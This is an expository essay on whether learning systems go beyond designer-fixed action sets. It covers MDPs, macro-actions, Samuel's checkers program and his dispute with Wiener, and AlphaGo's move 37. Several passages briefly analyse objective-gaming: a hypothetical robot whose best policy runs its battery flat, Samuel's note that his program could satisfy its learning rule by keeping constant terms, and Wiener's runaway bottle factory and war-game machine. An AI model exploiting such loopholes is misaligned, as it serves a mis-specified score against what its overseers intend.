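# Can machines generate options beyond their designers' pre-specified action sets?

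## What an action set is and what it means to go beyond it

An artificial system's action set is the collection of primitive actions, fixed by its designers, that it can take at a given moment. A chess program makes legal moves, a robot arm applies voltages to its motors, and a chatbot produces pieces of text. Learning and search can combine these actions into behaviour that the designers did not write down and sometimes did not expect. Since the nineteenth century, when Ada Lovelace wrote that a computing machine could not originate anything, people have disagreed about whether such behaviour is a new option (a course of action that a chooser could take) or only a consequence of the original specification.

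Suppose a small wheeled robot moves on a five-by-five grid of square floor tiles. Its designers give it four moves: one tile up, down, left or right. They put a charging point in the far corner and let the robot learn by trial and error how to reach it. After enough practice, it drives there by a short route. The designers programmed every move in that route but not the route itself, so whether the robot has gone beyond its action set depends on whether a whole route counts as an action.

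### States, actions, rewards and policies

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward), describes a system, called the agent, that acts in a series of time steps. At each step, the agent receives a state *s*, which describes its situation, and selects an action *a* from A(*s*), the action set for that state. One step later, the environment returns a numerical reward *r* and a new state *s′*. The probabilities p(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*) describe the environment completely. They depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Learning changes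 the policy to increase the reward expected over time, but it does not change A(*s*).

Designers can build their own judgement into A(*s*). In one of the textbook's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge. When its battery is high, it can only search or wait, because the designers judged that recharging would be foolish. They are probably right, but if they were wrong, the robot could never learn so with this action set.

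In software, a designer may specify the action set in one line. Gymnasium is a library that researchers use to build learning problems. Its tutorial *Create a Custom Environment* sets up a 5 by 5 grid and declares the action space as `Discrete(4)`. This gives four numbered choices, which a short table translates into right, up, left and down.

A system's interface is the channel through which its outputs affect anything outside it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an interface as a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, and an agent as a function from the history of the interaction to probabilities over the given actions. Under these definitions, no agent can produce an action outside its set. If "going beyond" the set meant producing such an action, such as a fifth move by an agent that has four moves on a grid, the answer to this report's question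 would be no by definition.

However, designers choose where the interface between the agent and its environment lies. In the textbook's example, a driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive. Turning left at a junction is a single action at one level and a long series of actions at another. The textbook's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, which usually puts even a robot's own motors outside the agent. So to check a claim that a system has produced a new action, we first have to specify the level at which its actions are described.

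### Four moves on a 5 by 5 grid

A primitive action is different from a sequence of actions, a policy, or an effect in the world. The designers of the robot on the tiles listed four primitive actions, but none of the sequences or policies that can be built from them. Over 20 steps, the robot can carry out 4²⁰ different sequences, about 1.1 trillion. A policy assigns a move to every tile, including tiles the robot may never visit, so unlike a sequence it still applies after a slip or a push. With 25 tiles there are 4²⁵ deterministic policies (those that always make the same move on the same tile), or about 10¹⁵. If the charging point changes place between runs, as the target does in Gymnasium's tutorial, the state has to record the positions of both the robot and the charging point. That gives 600 combinations and 4⁶⁰⁰ policies, roughly 10³⁶¹.

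An action's effect depends partly on the environment. In Gymnasium's grid, moving right at the right-hand edge leaves the agent where it was. In the textbook's 5 by 5 grid, all four moves from one special cell take the agent to the same distant cell and each earn a reward of 10.

Behaviours can also far outnumber their effects. Each of the 1.1 trillion sequences ends on one of 25 tiles. To cross from one corner to the opposite corner in eight moves, the fewest possible, the robot must make four moves right and four up, in any order. Of the 65,536 sequences of eight moves, 70 do this, so a robot moving at random would succeed about once in 936 attempts.

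### Macro-actions

A system can also store a useful routine and treat it as a single choice. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) formalized this idea in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Their routine has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives, for each state, the probability of stopping there. A routine for opening a door may start wherever there is a door, follows a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and stops when the door is open. They call such a routine an "option", but this report uses "macro-action", an older term for closely related structures, and keeps "option" for its everyday meaning. A primitive action is the special case that always stops after one step, so the agent can choose among long and short routines in the same way.

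Suppose the robot on the tiles acquires the macro-action "run right", which can start on any tile, always moves right, and stops at the right-hand wall. The robot now has a fifth choice, but the macro-action is made up of ordinary moves, so the robot could reach all the same tiles by making those moves one at a time. Sutton and colleagues make the general point that adding macro-actions doesn't change the best achievable reward, because an agent can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions. Removing the primitive actions and leaving only macro-actions can lower the best achievable reward.

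A macro-action does change how easily a search finds things. If the robot is also given "run up", it has six choices, and two of the 36 possible pairs of choices take it to the opposite corner. A random pair therefore has a one in 18 chance of getting there, compared with one in 936 for eight random moves.

Sutton and colleagues showed a similar gain on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a move goes in the intended direction two times in three and otherwise slips. They supplied eight macro-actions, two for each room, each leading to a hallway, and computed each cell's value for reaching a goal. With single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of computation. With the macro-actions and a goal in a hallway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the macro-actions alone could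 not fully solve the task, because they lead only to hallways. With both macro-actions and single moves, planning came close to the correct values everywhere by the fourth round. Sutton and colleagues also cite earlier work in which too many macro-actions slowed the search down.

### Actions that exist but that nobody has found

Finding the useful actions in a large action set is itself a problem. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) models a decision maker who is aware of only some of the available actions. It distinguishes the potential actions, the typically small subset that is useful, and the useful actions the decision maker already knows. In a video game, the potential actions might be every combination of inputs from every device. For someone trying to prove a theorem, they might in principle be a set of English texts.

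The model adds a special "explore" action, which may bring a new action to the decision maker's attention. Let D(1, *t*) be the probability that the *t*-th attempt succeeds, given that one action remains to be found and all earlier attempts failed. Whether the decision maker can learn to act near-optimally depends on the sum of these probabilities over all *t*. If every D(1, *t*) is below 1 and the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best possible. Halpern and colleagues give the example D(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)², in which the chance of never finding the missing action stays above one half however long the search goes on. If the sum is infinite, their algorithm learns to act near-optimally, though it may take a very long time. The sum is infinite when testing a finite space at random, because the chance of success is the same at every attempt. That chance can still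 be tiny. Finding one particular sequence among the 1.1 trillion on the grid would take about a trillion attempts on average.

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) applied the model to a humanoid robot learning to walk. An action here is a timed path of joint positions, and most such paths end in a fall. The robot learned forward and backward gaits that varied in efficiency and in whether they resembled human walking. The designers' description already contained these movements, so exploration brought them into use without enlarging the underlying set.

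### Three senses of "beyond"

People use "beyond what the designers specified" for three kinds of behaviour. Behaviour is *unlisted* if it consists of the given actions but no designer wrote it down. It is *unforeseen* if the designers did not expect it. It is *outside the vocabulary* if nobody can express it in the terms the designers used to describe the system. The same behaviour can go beyond what the designers specified in one of these senses but not in another.

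The robot's route to the charging point is unlisted, but any competent designer would expect it, and a list of tiles describes it fully. In the textbook's version of the can-collecting robot, a flat battery incurs a penalty of 3, and then someone rescues the robot and recharges it. Suppose that a search brings in ten cans on average and waiting brings in one, with one point of reward per can, and that each search has an even chance of running the charge down a level. The best policy is then to keep searching until the battery runs flat and someone rescues the robot, and never to choose to recharge. Designers who meant the robot to look after itself might well not have foreseen this policy, but it uses only listed actions and can be described in the existing vocabulary.

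A single listed action can also have an unforeseen result. Gymnasium warns readers not to forget the code that keeps the agent inside the grid. Without that code, a listed move past the edge puts the agent at position 5, although the declared positions run only from 0 to 4. This result is both unforeseen and outside the vocabulary. A result can also be outside the vocabulary without being unforeseen. For example, a real robot wears down the carpet, and its designers may expect this, but no combination of tiles and moves can express it.

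The answers differ because each term involves a different comparison. Whether a behaviour is "unlisted" depends on what the designers wrote, and they wrote so little (four moves, against 10¹⁵ policies) that almost everything a learning system does qualifies. Whether it is "unforeseen" depends on what particular people expected, so the same policy can be unforeseen to a beginner and obvious to an expert. Whether it is "outside the vocabulary" depends on how the description differs from what the system actually runs in. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, observe that a static simulator, even one with many adjustable settings, can offer experience only within the domain its makers designed it to simulate. Nothing outside the vocabulary can happen in a simulator that works exactly as described, so such behaviour requires either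 a fault in the program or a physical world that contains more than the description.

### Action sets that change over time

Designers can also let the action set change. In agents built on language models, *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) adds new actions to the model's output layer, and *AnyAct* (2026) keeps a changing selection from a larger stock of screen operations, shell commands and software interfaces.

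*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition that covers this case. It starts from an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, a tuple ⟨O, A, T, R⟩ of observations, primitive actions, a transition function and a reward function. It defines a process as anything that generates tokens over time, where a token can be anything. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time *t*, there is a later time *t′* at which it generates a token that is new to that observer. An *open-ended reinforcement learning problem* is a sequence of reinforcement learning problems in which an open-ended process generates at least one of the defining elements. These elements can be the action space, macro-actions, the observation space, the transition function, the reward function or whole reinforcement learning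 problems.

An open-ended process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct tokens, so nobody can confirm in a finite time that a process is open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues suggest measuring how fast an agent discovers new goals and extrapolating. The definition is also permissive. Because macro-actions count, a program that kept assembling longer routines from the same four moves would satisfy a lenient observer, even though the robot would never leave its 25 tiles. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that trivial cases qualify, such as the goal of counting to ever higher numbers, and say the definition's main limitation is that it does not require the agent to get better at anything.

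Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, press this objection and propose measuring useful information instead of novelty. Their measure is the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with a given expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. They treat only one-step problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set, with no changing state. If the set is finite, the quantity cannot exceed the logarithm of the set's size, which is 2 bits for four actions. Treating each of the 4²⁵ policies on the grid as a single action raises the limit to only 50 bits.

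An infinite action set does not by itself remove the difficulty. Zhu and Van Roy prove that when the average rewards of infinitely many actions are independent draws from the same distribution, useful information grows at most logarithmically with time. Their example of an open-ended environment has infinitely many components, each with its own unknown effect on the reward, and an action can switch on any finite number of them. The agent can then apply what it learns about one component to every action that includes it, and it always has more components to try.

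## Samuel's checkers program and his dispute with Norbert Wiener

The argument that a machine's outputs are only consequences of its inputs is more than a century older than these definitions of open-ended learning. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In the long notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

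Lovelace allowed that people might not know the Engine's results in advance. The Engine took its orders from punched cards, and whoever prepared them needed to know only which operations to perform, without having worked them through. In one of her examples, eliminating nine variables from ten equations takes 330 rounds of multiplying and subtracting, and three cards, reused, could do the work of 330. She also suggested inventing formulae arbitrarily and running them through the Engine to get results that people might not otherwise have thought of, though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement". She denied only that the Engine could anticipate mathematical truths. So an output can be unforeseen and still fall short of what she meant by originating something.

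### Turing's two replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that machines often surprised him and could learn. He admitted that the surprises came from his own haste. He would take risks when calculating how an experiment would turn out, forget his assumptions and then find that he was wrong.

One objection is that surprise depends on the observer. A passenger who has misread the timetable is surprised when a train leaves on time, but the train has not originated anything. Turing expected a critic to say that his surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. He answered that this is equally true when a person or a book surprises him. His answer treats people and machines alike, but it means surprise can't be a test of originality, since a book can surprise its reader without originating anything.

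Delacroix argued in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021) that surprise is a poor guide to originality for another reason. A pupil who has mastered long division has what she calls operational autonomy. Originating something takes creative autonomy, the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's own. Rainbows can surprise people without having either kind of autonomy. Her standard concerns the maker rather than the product, so a machine's outputs alone could not show whether it meets her standard.

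Turing argued more persuasively that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had put a small program on the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier replies. Someone with the program's text could work out each reply, but only by going through the steps. A machine can therefore derive consequences that nobody has worked out before.

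Turing's other reply was about learning. *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (Abramson, 2008) argues that his interest in learning machines is best understood as an answer to Lovelace. Turing proposed writing a program simple enough to resemble a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be largely ignorant of the machine's inner workings, so it is strange to claim that the machine does only what people know how to order it to do. Turing also considered the apparent paradox that learning can't change a machine's rules if those rules describe everything it will ever do. His solution was that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules and leaves the permanent ones the same. Nine years later, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a working program with this structure.

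### How the program chose a move

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel chose checkers (draughts) because its rules are simple but nobody knew a method that guaranteed a win or a draw. He estimated that exploring every possible game would take about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, so the program looked ahead only part of the way. It generated every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on, usually to a depth of at least three moves. It looked further when captures were pending, up to 20 moves, because a score taken during an exchange of pieces is unreliable.

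The program then scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose one move allows replies leading to scores of +20 and −5, and another allows replies leading to +7 and +3. The program would choose the second move, because its worst outcome is +3.

The program calculated each score as a weighted sum, which Samuel called a scoring polynomial. Each term measured one feature of the position as a difference between the two sides. Mobility, for example, was based on the number of squares a player's pieces could move to. If the machine was three ahead on mobility, with a weight of 4, and one behind on control of the centre, with a weight of 8, these two terms would contribute 12 − 8 = 4 to the score.

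Samuel did not let the program change one measure, the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, because it defined the program's task. He noted that if the sign of this measure were reversed, the program would learn to play a better and better game of "give-away" checkers.

### How the program changed its own scoring

Samuel supplied 38 terms besides piece advantage, with 16 in use at any time and 22 in reserve. The program had to determine which terms mattered, how much, and whether each counted for or against a position.

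The program had no teacher, so it checked its own scores against each other. After each move, it compared the score it had given the previous position with a score for the present position based on looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and the terms that had contributed positively needed more weight. If the later score was lower, they needed less. For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the direction of the term's contribution and the direction of the error. It gave the largest weight to the term with the strongest correlation and scaled the others to match. When a correlation turned negative, the program reversed the term's sign.

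In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a loophole in this method. The program could make its early scores match its later ones by keeping only terms that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. The fixed term for piece advantage prevented this.

After every move, the program also put a mark against the active term with the weakest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top. This happened every eight moves on average, so a rejected term became active again after 22 × 8 = 176 moves.

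The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its scoring after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won or was ahead at the end, Beta took over Alpha's scoring. If Beta did better, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the most important weight in Alpha's scoring to zero. Samuel included this drastic step because small improvements can lead to a scoring rule that is better than any similar rule but still far from the best.

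In the first 28 test games, at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. The program played extremely poorly for the first seven games, but by the end people were describing it as a better-than-average player. Alpha won 16 of the 28 games and lost 12. After Samuel made the learning steadier, partly by bringing in new terms only every 32 moves, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. The two series are hard to compare because a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's scoring during part of the second.

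Samuel reported that a computer could learn to beat its programmer at checkers in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. He was not a strong player, so this was a modest standard. The program did not imitate him or the experts. It played the middle game well, but it never learned conventional openings, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Learning changed the program's policy for choosing among legal moves but did not change its action set, which was the legal moves themselves. There are about 22 billion ways to pick 16 terms from 38, and each selection allows 65,536 patterns of plus and minus signs. This gives more than 10¹⁵ possible scoring rules, without counting different sizes of weight. Samuel could have written down very few of them, so the program arrived at a rule he had not listed.

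### A list the program could not extend

Samuel anticipated the criticism that choosing terms from a supplied list was much too simple and that the program should generate its own terms. He replied that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do this. The program reported how it had used each term it discarded, and a person could then remove the useless ones and write replacements.

Samuel used 27 simple terms and made the other 11 by combining pairs of them. A combined term might equal 1 when the machine was ahead on mobility and behind in the centre, and 0 otherwise. Each pair can be combined in four such ways, which gives 1,404 possible combined terms. A program could easily have generated all of these, but they would still have been based only on Samuel's 27 measurements of the board. Checkers experts seemed to use some concepts that he could not define well enough to program, and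 combinations of the existing terms might not have captured them. One useful term, which measured how the pieces were spread about a diagonal of the board, had nothing to do with ordinary checkers knowledge. Samuel, not the program, had found it more or less by accident.

Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel named five major defects of the earlier program. The first was that the machine had no effective procedure for generating new parameters, the features the terms measure. He reported some progress on the other four defects but none on this one. The learning had soon approached a plateau, which he blamed on the inadequacy of the "man-generated list" of parameters. Experts had helped him improve the list, but even the best players in the world were mostly unable to put what they knew into words.

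The fixed list of parameters was probably not the only cause of the plateau. Samuel's later program used much the same parameters, but instead of adding up a weighted score for each, it used tables that recorded how groups of them worked together. He thought this method was much better. He also made the search more efficient, so the program could look further ahead. The program improved greatly, which suggests that the first program had not made full use of the list. It still fell short of the best human players. In a 1965 match, the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game played in person.

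Samuel also remarked that these improvements to the search came from human learning. He wrote that it would be nice to give that task to the computer, but nobody had found a practical way to do it. Systems that learn their own features, such as the Go program AlphaGo, reached master strength only decades later.

### The exchange in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He saw Samuel's program as evidence that people were too relaxed about automation. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May, attacked the belief that a machine can give out only what someone has put into it. He wrote that people who believed this often went on to assume that a man-made machine must always remain under human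 control.

Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. He accepted that a checkers machine might have a rigid "repertory of factors" to consider, but he said that people who had played against such machines reported originality in their tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and in the detailed weighting of their strategy.

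Most of Wiener's argument was about time. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later. But he argued that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, when criticism is useless. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learned to conduct war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

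Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as saying that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions. Any intentions a machine seems to have, he wrote, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him naming his opponent with the words "Wiener, to the contrary".

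### What "put in" covers

Wiener and Samuel agreed on how the program worked. Both knew that Samuel had supplied the rules, the list of terms and the learning procedure, and that the program then beat him. Samuel's paper stated that the correct signs and weights of the terms were "unknown and unspecified" when learning began. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface he signed in 1963, Wiener granted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. He denied only that the designer must have foreseen all its new habits.

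Wiener argued that Samuel had not foreseen the program's moves, because a designer who had would have won easily. Samuel's program beat him rather consistently for a considerable period, until he improved with more instruction and practice. These wins are limited evidence, because a program that learns nothing can also beat its author by looking further ahead. The author may understand the method completely but be unable to carry it out fast enough, just as a pocket calculator's designer can't match it at long multiplication. The program's weights are better evidence, because Samuel did not know what they should be and the program found workable values from the results of play.

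Samuel's claim depends on what "put in" means. If it covers everything that follows from the program and its data, the claim is true of every program that works correctly. In that sense, Euclid put every theorem of his geometry into the axioms. But then the claim can't help us predict how much a particular program will do that its author did not expect, which is what Wiener was asking about. If "put in" covers only what the programmer had in mind, the weights in Samuel's own program are a counterexample. Wiener added in *God and Golem* that a learning machine gets part of its playing personality from its opponents, so not everything that goes in comes from the programmer.

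The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* gives a later version of Samuel's view, that the computer does not think but preserves our thoughts in executable form. This fairly describes the look-ahead and the rule for revising the weights, because Samuel had thought out both. It fits the weights themselves less well, because they did not preserve any earlier thought of his.

Samuel's claim about intentions has a similar problem. He was right that the program's aim came from him, and the example of give-away checkers shows that changing a single sign could have reversed it. But the danger in Wiener's examples comes from what Samuel called subsidiary intentions. The bottle factory's owner told it to maximize production, so it makes more bottles than the owner wants. Tracing the behaviour to a human instruction may settle who is responsible, but it does not help anyone notice the problem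 in time. Samuel's reply therefore leaves this part of Wiener's warning unanswered.

However, Wiener's word "transcend" suggests more than the checkers program did. Samuel had not specified its play in advance and often did not foresee it, but the program made only legal moves and judged positions only by features he had defined.

Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier and more hopeful papers, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that these fears had proved largely unjustified. His judgement was about the computers of the previous two decades, few of which could learn or act fast enough to test the warning. In the same comments, he criticized Wiener for assuming in 1952 that tasks that were difficult for computers were impossible.

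Samuel and Wiener also disagreed about people. Wiener conceded that the machine almost certainly had a narrower choice of policies than a human player, but he thought its limits were not essentially different from those that intelligence and imagination place on a human. Turing had similarly asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. If human ideas follow from heredity, teaching and experience, then Samuel's argument rules out human originality as well. Samuel saw this, and avoided the conclusion by denying that human actions are mechanical. His argument therefore needs a further argument about the human will to separate machines from people, and the behaviour of a checkers program cannot provide one.

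## AlphaGo's move 37: a new strategy from a fixed list of moves

The rules of Go, like those of checkers, fix the action set. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. On each turn, a player either places a stone on one of the 361 points or passes, so no position offers more than 362 actions. Most offer fewer, because the rules exclude occupied points and a few others. A program's play can therefore be new only in how it chooses among these actions.

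Go's fixed list of moves allows an enormous number of games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences. The paper describes AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

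AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, surprised Lee and the commentators. Fan Hui said it went against all conventional teaching, according to Google Arts & Culture. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, Lee had thought of the program as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind and he called AlphaGo creative.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

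AlphaGo combined a tree search with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training. Its policy network gave every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move, and it was right 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. They then trained a copy of it by playing it against earlier versions of itself and rewarding it only for winning. Finally, they trained a value network to predict the winner from a given position, using one position from each of 30 million games that the improved copy played against itself.

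The search kept three numbers for each move *a* in a position *s*: the policy network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average result Q. In each simulation, it repeatedly chose the move with the highest sum of Q(*s*, *a*) and a bonus proportional to P(*s*, *a*) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*)). When it reached the end of the tree it had built so far, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the finish, and used that average to update Q for every move it had followed. After many simulations, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

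Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 40% and another a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the two have equal values of Q. After 3,999 visits to the first move, its bonus is proportional to 0.4/4,000, or 0.0001. The second move, still unvisited, has the same bonus, so the search is about to try it. If the value network and the fast games then rate the second move higher, its Q rises and the search returns to it increasingly often. Evaluation learned from self-play can therefore outweigh a prediction learned from people. Silver and colleagues describe the version that beat Fan Hui, but the version that played Lee used a similar approach, so this is probably how move 37 was chosen.

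Some earlier Go programs searched only moves that were likely according to a model of human play. With a strict enough cut-off, such a program would never have searched move 37, even though it was legal. AlphaGo's designers kept every legal move in the search tree, so the search could still reach unlikely moves, but took longer to do so.

### What the figure of 1 in 10,000 measured

DeepMind gives move 37 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". This was AlphaGo's estimate, based on its training on human games, of how likely a human player was to choose the move in that position. It was not a count of past human choices in that position, because by move 21 almost every professional game has followed a sequence found in no other recorded game. The figure also does not measure the move's quality or the chance that AlphaGo would play it.

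The figure of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable than it sounds. When a few natural moves take up most of the probability, many of the others must have very low probabilities. At most 36 stones were on the board, which left at least 325 empty points, so even a player choosing at random would pick any given point only about once in 325 attempts. AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play move 37 was about 30 times lower than that. Most moves with such low probabilities are bad, and move 37 stood out because it was both unlikely and good. DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win his only game of the match. People can therefore also find strong moves to which a model of human play gives a very low probability.

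Chance also played a part. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might not have played the move, because training involves randomness and self-play might never have explored moves of that kind. If so, DeepMind's program and data did not by themselves determine that AlphaGo would play it. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in would then be true only if random numbers also count as "put in".

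### Features that nobody supplied

Samuel's program could judge positions only by the terms on his list. AlphaGo's networks formed most of their features during training, although the designers also supplied some by hand. These raised the policy network's accuracy in predicting human moves only slightly, from 55.7% with just the board and recent moves to 57.0% with all the features. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that used no hand-made features or human games.

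Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, starting from random weights. A single network took in the current and recent board positions and produced move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero used this network to run a search of 1,600 simulations, which usually found stronger moves than the network's probabilities alone suggested. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the probabilities closer to the search's results and the estimate closer to the actual winner. The better network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

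Samuel's program had also learned from looking ahead, but unlike AlphaGo Zero it could not change what it measured. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It had rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and it came to prefer previously unknown variations. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse.

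AlphaGo Zero's random start also distinguishes it from language models, which begin with human text. Yue, Chen and colleagues draw this contrast in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

AlphaZero learned chess by self-play too. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although its training included no human games. The designers supplied the rules, the reward for winning, the structure of the network and the search method, but they did not specify what makes a position good.

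### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Experts would have had little to learn from these programs if the programs had found only what experts already knew. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made within the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to estimate the chance of winning after each professional's move and after the move KataGo preferred. If the preferred move gave a 55% chance and the professional's gave 52%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100. They rated a game as more novel the sooner it produced a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game.

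The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, but both quality and novelty rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Before the new programs, novel moves, meaning those that broke with recorded play, scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

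Memorizing the programs' moves probably doesn't fully explain why professionals improved. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game is in a position its players have never seen. To check whether players had copied their new moves from programs, the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's own games to the record, as if they had been played before AlphaGo's victory. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

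The timing does not prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes better evidence from a natural experiment. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This supports the claim that the programs improved the quality of play, but it does not show whether novelty was the reason.

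Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect. In 118,348 human games played from 1600 to 2024, AI produced only a modest and short-lived change in opening moves. But Beheim looked at the first two moves of each game, where players have few sensible choices. Professionals could keep opening in much the same way and still depart from known play by the tenth move.

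### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether AlphaZero's network held chess knowledge that the best human players lacked. They represented a concept as a vector **v** in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. From a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected and a worse line that it had also explored. They looked for a **v** with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfied **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*, where **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations in the better and worse lines. Such a vector represents something that the better line has more of, or, if the inequality is reversed, something that it avoids.

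Schut and colleagues kept a concept vector only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the vectors they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

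Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, solving a total of 13 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 afterwards. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

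In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination in this position was new to the grandmaster.

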